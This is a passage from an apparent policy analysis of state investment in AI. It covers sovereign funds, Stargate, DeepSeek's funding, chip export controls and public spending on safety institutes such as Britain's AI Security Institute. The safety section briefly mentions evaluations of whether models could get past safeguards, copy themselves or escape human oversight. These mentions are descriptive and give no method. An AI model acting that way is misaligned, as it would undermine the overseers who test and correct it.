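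The state has its own conflict of interest as both shareholder and customer. The fund announced its investment in Fractile on 11 November, and less than four weeks later the government announced a contract to buy from the company. A large order raises the value of the state's shares, which gives officials a reason to favour companies the fund partly owns. However, the government had been open since June about its plan to combine investment with purchasing, and Lumai won a contract even though it was not on the fund's list of investments. Publishing the bids' technical scores would show whether the three winners had the best chips.

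### Mistral and Cohere

France and Canada have supported companies that train large language models, but at different stages. The French state, through Bpifrance, was one of more than a dozen investors in Mistral's first funding round in 2023. Canada's largest support for Cohere came when the company was already well established.

| | Mistral (France) | Cohere (Canada) |
|---|---|---|
| Public equity | Bpifrance, from the €105 million first round in June 2023; amount undisclosed | Up to C$1.6 billion promised in October 2026 |
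| Private money beside it | Most of the first round and of later rounds, including €1.7 billion in 2025 | Over US$900 million raised before the 2024 grant, a little of it public; about C$5.4 billion sought in the 2026 round |
| Public help with computing | Support from the operators of Leonardo, an EU-backed supercomputer | Up to C$240 million from 2025 |
| Government as customer | Framework agreement with the armed forces ministry | Agreement to explore uses in the public service |
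| Research | Based in Paris, with offices abroad | Based in Toronto, with offices abroad |
| Training | First on Leonardo and CoreWeave machines; now building its own European data centres | First on American infrastructure; some planned for Ontario |
| Ownership | Founders, the Dutch company ASML, American venture firms and others | Founders and investors from several countries, including Germany's Schwarz |

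Bpifrance invested in Mistral early, but its money was probably not decisive, because Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta and American investors were competing to fund such teams in 2023. Canada's money came late, but its share of Cohere's 2026 round would be about 23 per cent, far more than Britain's share of Fractile's round can have been. Canada's money is more likely to have affected the size of the round, or whether Cohere could complete it on acceptable terms.

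Mistral and Cohere have both kept their headquarters at home. This is poor evidence that conditions on public investment keep companies from moving, because France has published none for Mistral. A simpler explanation is that European governments and companies want a supplier that is not American, which gives Mistral a commercial reason to stay French. Cohere has a similar reason to remain Canadian. DeepMind has stayed in London under Google, so a foreign takeover doesn't always move research abroad.

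### What conditions can enforce

The British fund's test is loose. A company counts as "anchored" if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large part of its staff are in the UK, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). A company could therefore move its headquarters to California, keep a large engineering team in Bristol and still qualify.

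Canada's conditions for Cohere are stricter, and paying in stages gives the government a way to enforce them. How much Cohere would lose by breaking a promise depends on what other investors would offer:

loss = money still to come − what others would pay for the same shares + any penalty

Suppose the state has yet to pay Cohere C$400 million, and private investors would pay C$360 million for the same shares. Without a penalty, breaking the promise would cost Cohere only C$40 million, or nothing if private investors matched the state's price. The closer the state's terms are to those of other investors, the less a company loses by giving up the state's money. This is a particular problem for Britain, because its fund advertises "market terms". Once the state has made its last payment, only a penalty or a duty to repay can hold the company to its promise.

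Share rights could give the state more control. Under British company law, a shareholder with more than 25 per cent of the votes can block major decisions such as changing the company's constitution. Stakes of 0.2 per cent are too small for this, and venture contracts often oblige small shareholders to sell when the majority does. The state could then have to sell its shares, perhaps at a profit, even though it had invested to keep the company in the country.

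A government can instead ask for a golden share, a single share with a veto over a sale or a move abroad. The veto applies however little the state has invested, but other investors will pay less for a company they may not be able to sell. The strongest companies can refuse, so the fund would be left with companies with fewer offers. EU law also restricts golden shares, which makes them harder for France to use than for Britain.

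A government can stop a foreign takeover without owning shares in the company. Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block or attach conditions to purchases of companies in sensitive fields, including computing hardware and some kinds of AI. The law protects Fractile from an unwanted buyer at least as well as the fund's shares do, but neither can stop its employees from leaving. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, an American model developer, and licensed its technology without buying the company.

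Conditions work better when the support itself is tied to a location. Isambard-AI is in Bristol, so the government knows where a start-up uses its allotted hours. A purchase contract can let the buyer withhold payment until the chips arrive and perform as promised. A government that wanted frontier training at home could likewise release each instalment only after the operator's records showed that a company had completed a training run of an agreed size on domestic machines. The published terms for Mistral, Cohere and the British portfolio contain no such clause. The clause would also require a large enough domestic machine, and Britain's new AI supercomputer is not due until 2030.

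## What does state support add in the United States and China?

Most governments with AI programmes want to catch up with the frontier or keep a promising company at home. The United States and China already have developers at or near the frontier, most of which grew with private funding. State support can therefore only speed them up, influence what they do or slow their rivals.

### Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI. The named investors were these three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The federal government promised no money, so any state money in the original plan came from the Emirates.

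Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in June 2024, seven months before the announcement. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl financed the buildings, largely with bank loans. Oracle supplies the chips, and OpenAI pays for the computing over many years.

The first buildings in Abilene were running by September 2025. In August 2026 the campus led the Texas data-centre projects under construction, which were worth nearly $90 billion in total, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center*. A New Mexico site was also under construction in September. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing computing capacity.

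Most of Stargate is still a plan. At $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $500 billion would pay for about 11 gigawatts, but the Abilene campus is designed for about 1.2. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of an American trade article, reported in July 2026 that the project faced serious risks and that its organisers had yet to prove they could build on the promised scale.

The Ohio site is the best evidence of what happens when the state does not share the risk. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the federal government might "backstop" loans for AI chips. The White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, and OpenAI said it did not want government guarantees for its data centres. In July 2026 SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described a possible loan guarantee from Nvidia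 instead of the government.

OpenAI leased the campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy the following month. Its reported size is 10 gigawatts in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, and 8 in Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. Nvidia put $1.5 billion into SB Energy and agreed to a restructured guarantee for a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has its own reason to take the risk. A federal guarantee might have financed the whole campus at once, but Nvidia agreed to back the first phase without one.

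### Permits, power and tax relief

The US government has mainly helped with permits, land, power and diplomacy. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up their reviews of large data centres, and the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants. American diplomats negotiated the agreements behind the Gulf data centres. In February 2026 the administration named a SoftBank-led gas power project near Portsmouth, Ohio, among the first investments under a trade deal with Japan. The plant would cost up to $33 billion and could power most of a campus the size of SB Energy's.

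Such help can be worth more than a grant. Opening a 1-gigawatt site with 500,000 GPUs six months sooner is worth up to $5.3 billion, at the rate of $2.40 an hour used earlier for each idle GPU. The EU plans to spend close to that amount, €5 billion, on all seven gigafactories. But states, counties and electricity companies control many of the permissions a data centre needs, and they can refuse them. Industrial Info Resources reported a new moratorium on data-centre approvals in Texas.

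Tax relief costs the government money without appearing as AI spending. A 2025 US law lets companies deduct the full price of servers from their taxable income in the first year, instead of spreading it over about six tax years. Companies pay the same tax, but later. At a 21 per cent tax rate and an 8 per cent cost of capital, the delay is worth about 2.6 per cent of the price, or $2.6 billion on $100 billion of servers. Every buyer gets the relief, including those that would have bought the servers anyway, so it probably produces little extra investment for its cost.

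### Federal equity, defence contracts and the Genesis Mission

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy a 9.9 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It had already awarded Intel this money: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure defence chips. The deal therefore added no public money, but it gave the government shares in return for funding it would otherwise have given away, and it ended any doubt about whether Intel would be paid.

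Private companies also invested in Intel. SoftBank announced a $2 billion investment four days before the government deal, and Nvidia announced one of $5 billion about a month after it. The government's stake may have reassured Nvidia, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest because it planned to develop chips with Intel. The government's stake affects where companies can make chips more than where they train models. Intel does not develop frontier models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's leading AI chips.

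The Defense Department supports frontier developers as a customer. In the summer of 2025 it signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. Three months after the order it raised $65 billion, more than 300 times the contract's maximum value, so it did not need government business to attract investors.

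The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to use AI in scientific research. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. In December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part. The order appropriated no money, but developers gain access to difficult problems, specialist data and scientists who can judge the results, none of which they can easily buy.

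The US Department of Energy's computing plans are closer to frontier scale. In October 2025 it announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build a machine with 100,000 GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. That is about the minimum for the second phase of a larger EU gigafactory. But the machine is meant for science, and the companies in the Genesis Mission already have larger ones.

### DeepSeek's first outside investors

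DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in Hangzhou. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, and it relied on High-Flyer's funding for almost three years. In that time it released V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, and then V4 in April 2026. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) described V4 as the largest open-weight model until then and reported that it runs on Huawei chips.

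DeepSeek did not take outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. In April, the amount under discussion had been at least $300 million, at a valuation of $10 billion. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no voting rights and cannot sell their stakes for five years.

China's national AI fund was reportedly the only exception. It invested 1 billion yuan directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time, according to a June 2026 report on the financial site 金融界. This account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to The Information, an American technology publication.

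A second round followed in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) identified the investors from company registration records. The yuan amounts for this round are derived from the investors' reported percentages.

| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | Over 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
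| Valuation | Over $50 billion | About $92 billion |
| Largest investors | Liang (about 20 billion yuan), Tencent (10 billion planned), the battery maker CATL (5 billion planned) | Tencent and CATL, about 10 billion yuan each |
| State-linked investors | National AI fund, 1 billion yuan | China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity, about 8 billion yuan each; China Telecom, amount not given |

The national fund supplied about 2 per cent of the first round, which would have bought roughly 0.3 per cent of the company. It could have invested far more, since its registered capital is about 60 billion yuan. The small sum and the special terms suggest that the fund was more interested in having a position inside DeepSeek than in financing the company. With so few votes, the fund cannot overrule Liang. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI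 rivalry* that Liang secured his control by leading the round himself. But the Chinese government has many other ways to influence a Chinese company.

State-linked investors put at least 16 times as much into DeepSeek in the autumn. They included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Their money was probably not decisive either, because strong investor demand led DeepSeek to roughly double its original target of 50 billion yuan. If China Mobile had not invested, another investor would probably have taken its place.

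DeepSeek does need capital, though. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that the autumn round was mainly to fund computing power and that DeepSeek was building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. A hedge fund could pay for V3, but perhaps not for the models DeepSeek plans next.

### Does state capital follow success?

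DeepSeek closely fits the claim that state capital follows success. The state bought shares after the company had built strong models, when private investors were already competing to invest. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, also started with private money. By early 2024, the internet company Alibaba alone had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 per cent of Moonshot.

Zhipu is a counterexample, because state-backed funds were investing in it by 2023, well before its models ranked among the best open-weight ones. It grew out of Tsinghua, a state university in Beijing, and funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also invested in early 2025. We cannot tell whether Zhipu would have found enough private money without the state. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese government venture funds have backed thousands of other AI firms, so early state investment is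 common in China even though it did not produce DeepSeek.

Defenders of public spending can also reply that shareholdings show little of what the state did. It had already paid for universities, laboratories, power lines, data centres and chip factories. The argument is stronger for some of these than for others, because DeepSeek did not use all of them.

There is a good case that public education has helped China develop frontier AI. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked only in China, where most universities are public. ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024) describes a small image-and-text model developed by a Tsinghua laboratory and the start-up ModelBest, which a Stanford University model later turned out to resemble closely. Still, many countries have good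 public universities and no frontier developer, so education cannot be the whole explanation. Some of that education also took place abroad, as with Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

Public computing capacity explains less of where frontier AI is developed. China planned to build data centres in its western provinces for users in the east, and aimed for 300 exaflops of national capacity by 2025. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counted 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres in China as of 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips of its own, so this network was not an important input to that model.

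The same was true of public spending on chips, at least until recently. China's three national chip funds, launched in 2014, 2019 and 2024, have registered capital of about 690 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion. They contributed nothing obvious to DeepSeek's V3, which ran on American chips. V4 runs on Huawei chips, whose production depends on chip makers the state has supported for years. Public money therefore seems to have helped DeepSeek first through its staff and later through its hardware, with a long stretch of private funding in between.

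### How the chip controls work

The United States can influence Chinese developers without paying anyone, by restricting chip exports. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that these controls are aimed at AI, because advanced models need so much computing power. The first broad controls, in October 2022, banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Nvidia then designed a slower version, the H800, that complied with the rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Washington had also banned by the time V3 appeared. V3 is therefore weak evidence that controls do not work, since the first rules allowed the chips it was trained on.

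Other controls limit China's ability to make its own chips by blocking the most advanced machines for printing circuits and restricting high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined performance of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Memory currently limits Huawei's output most. With only Chinese-made memory, that output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

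*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the buildings could use by counting and measuring the cooling units in satellite images. They checked whether each building was operating by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured blurs that moving fans leave in the images. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

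Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger data centre has about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. It puts the data centre's cost so far at $6.4 billion. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity. At Horinger's cost per unit of capacity, all the money DeepSeek raised in the autumn would buy less than a fifth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

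Horinger is still large enough for a frontier training run of the recent past. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months there, or between three and thirteen given the uncertainty in the chip count. Colossus 2 would need about two weeks. In practice the gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently and other customers also need the machines. Controls on this scale make a single large run slow and expensive, but not impossible. They are a greater obstacle to the many experiments that come before it and to serving millions of users afterwards.

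Even Horinger relies partly on foreign parts. Nearly all its chips are of one type, and when engineers took apart a chip of that type, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026.

China's plentiful electricity makes up for some of this. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of server power for each H100-equivalent, roughly three times as much as a site with Nvidia's recent chips. With enough power, China can run less efficient chips, as long as it can make enough of them.

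### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, Chinese developers could avoid the controls legally by renting Nvidia chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a summary of a South China Morning Post report, put this foreign capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is higher than Huawei's output for the year.

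A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in foreign data centres. Companies now need a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the rule cut off all foreign capacity, Chinese developers would lose more computing power than Huawei could replace in a year. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access completely, unnamed sources told The Business Times.

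The rule may be less strict in practice, since the government can grant licences and may struggle to find out who is renting which machines. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes two directions for US policy, a trade-off with China or strict enforcement, and predicts something in between.

### Restriction compared with subsidy

The chip controls can raise the price of computing for Chinese developers that have to buy from Huawei. If Huawei's newest chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 performs about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar. A Chinese developer would then need a refund of about 70 per cent to match the American price, and Beijing's city government refunds up to 30 per cent. Refunds do not help when chips are unavailable. The price gap is smaller for serving models, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. The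 two chips may cost about the same relative to their memory speed.

So far, export controls on chips have probably changed Chinese AI capability more than state investment in developers has. At Horinger's cost, the national AI fund's 1 billion yuan would buy about 1,900 H100-equivalents, while the controls affect millions. A supporter of the controls quoted in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* said that without them "the largest supercomputers for AI would already be in China". Loosening the controls could also have a large effect. After Trump decided in December 2025 to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that 3 million of these chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

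China has less computing power than the United States partly because of export controls, but Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would have bought fewer of them than their American rivals did. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of the two causes.

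A gap in computing power does not lead to an equally large gap in capability. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, close to the roughly ten to one in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months, a developer with a ninth of the computing power and no other help would be about 25 months behind, but Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by TIME.

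Chinese developers seem to make up for most of the computing gap through measures such as concentrating their chips on a few projects and learning from American methods. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. RAND argues that the gap's larger effect is on how many AI systems each economy can run at once.

Export controls also have drawbacks that appear in no government budget. They put at risk Nvidia's revenue from China, which was about $17 billion in its 2025 financial year, nearly three times what the US government spent on AI grants and contracts in 2024. They also protect Huawei from its strongest competitor in the Chinese market. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Tighter controls therefore give Huawei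 customers it might not have won otherwise, and their orders help pay for better chips. Epoch AI doubts that this will close the gap before 2030, but the controls could still lose their effect over fifteen years.

Most governments can invest in AI but cannot restrict other countries' access to advanced chips. The United States can do so because its companies design the best chips and its allies make the machines that produce them. Canada and India have nothing comparable to withhold. Chip restrictions also raise the American share of frontier development by holding China back, without adding training runs in any country.

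The November rule is a poor test of how much rented chips matter because too much else changed in the same month. Washington and the American laboratories also moved against smuggled chips and distillation, according to Parekh (2026) in *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, who expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives the same upper figure. If the gap widens to nine months, it will be hard to tell how much came from the chips and how much from Chinese developers losing access to the output of American models.

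## Does public money change where safety work happens?

Safety work costs much less than frontier training, and public money seems to have had a clearer effect on where it happens. The best example is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models and studies how to keep them under control. Its budget was only £66 million in 2025/26, but it has over 100 technical staff. One estimate put the number of technical AI safety researchers worldwide at about 600 in 2025.

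### What governments spend on safety institutes

Britain set up the first state-backed institute of this kind in November 2023, and other governments followed. The figures below come from different years, and several date from an institute's founding, so they are only a rough guide to the institutes' current sizes.

| Institute | Published size | Year of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | 2025/26 |
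| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress, under its earlier name | 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | 2024 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff, with a government plan for 200 | 2025 |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff planned | 2024 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million for the university centre that became the institute | 2022 |

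The American institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Its 2024 funding was about a ninth of the British institute's budget. Even if that funding has since tripled, Britain spends nearly three times as much as the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

Where a national package has a separate line for safety, its share is

share = public money for safety work ÷ all public money in the package

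| Package | Safety line | All public money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 budget | C$50 million | C$2.4 billion | 2% |
| UK, 2025 spending review | £240 million | £2 billion | 12% |
| UK, October 2026 | £120 million | £621 million | 19% |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives both British figures for 2025. HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million in October 2026. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the October package at about £600 million, while the items listed in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) total £621 million.

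The last share depends heavily on what counts as safety. EconoTimes assigns £415 million, or 67 per cent, to four security programmes, but three of them mostly use AI to detect diseases or find weaknesses in computer networks. This work may protect people from misuse of AI, but it is not research into the dangers of the models themselves, so the table includes only the money for AISI.

The October money also reversed a small cut. DSIT, the science and technology department, had planned to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million. If the government spreads the extra £120 million evenly over the last three of those years, the budget will rise to £100 million a year.

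### Staff and access

AISI recruited people who had run teams at frontier companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to AISI's *About* page. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, joined as chief technology officer. She became vice-chair in September 2026 and advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

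A government cannot match what these companies pay, but it can offer researchers early access to unreleased models from several competing developers, which no single company can. AISI's staff measure how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, try to get past its safeguards, and check whether it could copy itself or escape human oversight. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they were evaluating the newest generation of models in October 2026, after work with developers and the US government.

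Testing open-weight models requires nobody's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

The institute also has priority access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion. Britain's machines are too small for frontier training, but much safety research involves running experiments on finished models, and this needs far less computing. A national computing programme can therefore be useful for safety work even if it attracts no large training runs.

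### Who gets the grants

The Alignment Project, the largest grant programme run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), pays for research into making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and 60 received funding, at an average of about £450,000 each.

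OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or 21 per cent. The other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropic funders, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The announcements give no amounts for these partners, so public funding could be up to £21.4 million, and the leverage ratio is at least 1.3.

The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The three that AISI chose to describe are all led from North America:

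- LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. One of their questions is how a system's behaviour changes if its designers make it forget things.
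- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict.

Britain's other large programme is Safeguarded AI, worth £59 million, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. Its researchers want to prove that an AI system's actions are safe. For this they need a mathematical model of the part of the world where the system acts, a precise statement of acceptable outcomes, and a program that checks a proof that the system's plan satisfies the statement. The proof is only as reliable as the model of the world, so the method suits a power grid better than open-ended conversation. ARIA's annual allocation will rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, according to CaSE, a British science campaign group. ARIA could therefore afford more such work, but it also funds many other fields.

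These sums are large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the original £15 million (about $20 million) with the $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer, announced its own $40 million funding call in early 2025. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies back, gave just over $5 million to 11 projects in the round described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

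### New work, moved work or a new name?

Some of the change is only in the name. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said the British institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) stressed national security and crime when he explained its new direction to parliament as technology secretary. But the institute still studies alignment and loss of control, and it launched the Alignment Project five months after the name change.

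Some safety work changed employers but stayed in the same country. Irving and Summerfield had both worked for DeepMind in London. If DeepMind replaced them, Britain gained two senior safety researchers; otherwise, the state took over work that a company had been paying for. But their work did change, because DeepMind employees cannot test OpenAI's unreleased models.

The grants are the best evidence of new work, because they reach people outside the field. Without the money, the Yale and MIT economists would probably have kept working on economics. LawZero is a weaker case, since it had already raised about $30 million from philanthropists when it launched. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, applicants to the institute's smaller £5 million Challenge Fund have to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That rule is sensible, but it relies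 on applicants' own accounts of whether they meet it.

A better test would compare the later work of the Alignment Project's 60 winners with that of the 41 shortlisted teams that received no funding, especially those with similar scores. AISI could use this comparison to estimate how much the grants added, much as Howell did for American energy companies.

New safety work can also stop when the funding ends, since a physicist who has spent two years on alignment can easily go back to physics. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. The AI Security Institute now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants.

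### Where safety researchers work

There is little data on where AI safety work happens. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 2 per cent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. American institutions led this safety research, and Chinese ones were less prominent in it than in AI research generally. These papers predate every institute in the table, so they provide a baseline but cannot show the effect of public money.

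*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, estimates that 600 technical researchers work on the risks of advanced AI, based on a count by organisation. If most of AISI's 100 technical staff fit this definition, they make up about a sixth of the field. If half of them would have done safety work in Britain anyway, at DeepMind or a university, the institute has shifted about 50 people, or 8 per cent of the world total, to Britain. No programme for frontier training has had an effect close to that size, though a broader definition of safety work would make the percentage much smaller.

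Safety teams inside the frontier companies are hard to count because the companies define them differently and rarely publish figures. In August 2024 Fortune reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the company's staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. AISI was several times larger by that count. The figure is old, and company teams have probably grown since. They can also change how the company trains its next model, while an institute such as AISI can only report what is wrong with it.

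### Why a small sum goes further

The rule for location explains part of the difference. In the earlier example, a team of 200 frontier researchers lost $600 million by moving, mostly because it made worse use of $4 billion of computing. A safety team with the same pay but only $200 million of computing would lose $220 million. The same 17 per cent subsidy, worth $340 million, would be enough to move it.

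There are also few frontier models to test. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, with each doing one or two a year. A hundred specialists can examine a good part of that output. Developers now release new versions more often than he expected, which adds to the workload, but it still grows far more slowly than the cost of training.

A company will pay for safety work that stops its model from embarrassing it or leaking customers' data. It has much less reason to pay for research that would prevent a rival's accident, or for a test whose result might delay its own product. A government that funds such work therefore has few other funders to crowd out.

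Spillovers to other countries are also less of a problem for safety work than for a frontier model. A country that pays for alignment research in Montreal still benefits if American developers use the results, because its citizens use American models. Britain's grants abroad may therefore be a good way to protect the British public, even though they do little to raise Britain's share of safety work.

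### Dependence on the companies

AISI depends on access that companies can withdraw, because British law does not require developers to hand over a model before release. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), asked companies not to release a system if they "cannot adequately control the risks". Narayan also promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and the government is considering how to have companies report serious AI incidents and near misses. Requiring companies to give testers access would do more to secure the institute's work than another £120 million.

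The US government can also interrupt access, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. An institute in London with 500 staff could still be unable to test an American model if the US government decided to keep it within the country.

OpenAI and Anthropic also fund the Alignment Project, and they have promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, on top of £100 million of public money. If the companies provide the full amount and the credits are counted at list price, the leverage ratio is 3. But credits cost a developer less than their list price, and a laboratory that builds its methods around two companies' models will find it awkward to come into conflict with either company.

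People also move in both directions between public bodies and frontier companies. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September 2026 over a role at Anthropic, and the chair of a parliamentary committee said questions about conflicts of interest remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). A small field will always have such overlaps. If an institute excluded everyone who had worked at a frontier company or would later join one, few of its staff would understand frontier models.

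There is little sign that dependence has kept AISI quiet about the general danger. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, as Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) records. But a warning about the whole industry loses the institute little goodwill. It would be harder for the institute to say publicly that one named company should not release a finished model.

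Safety money can also pay for capability work. The Stanford project will test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers will want the change whether or not it makes models safer.

### Does state investment speed up a race?

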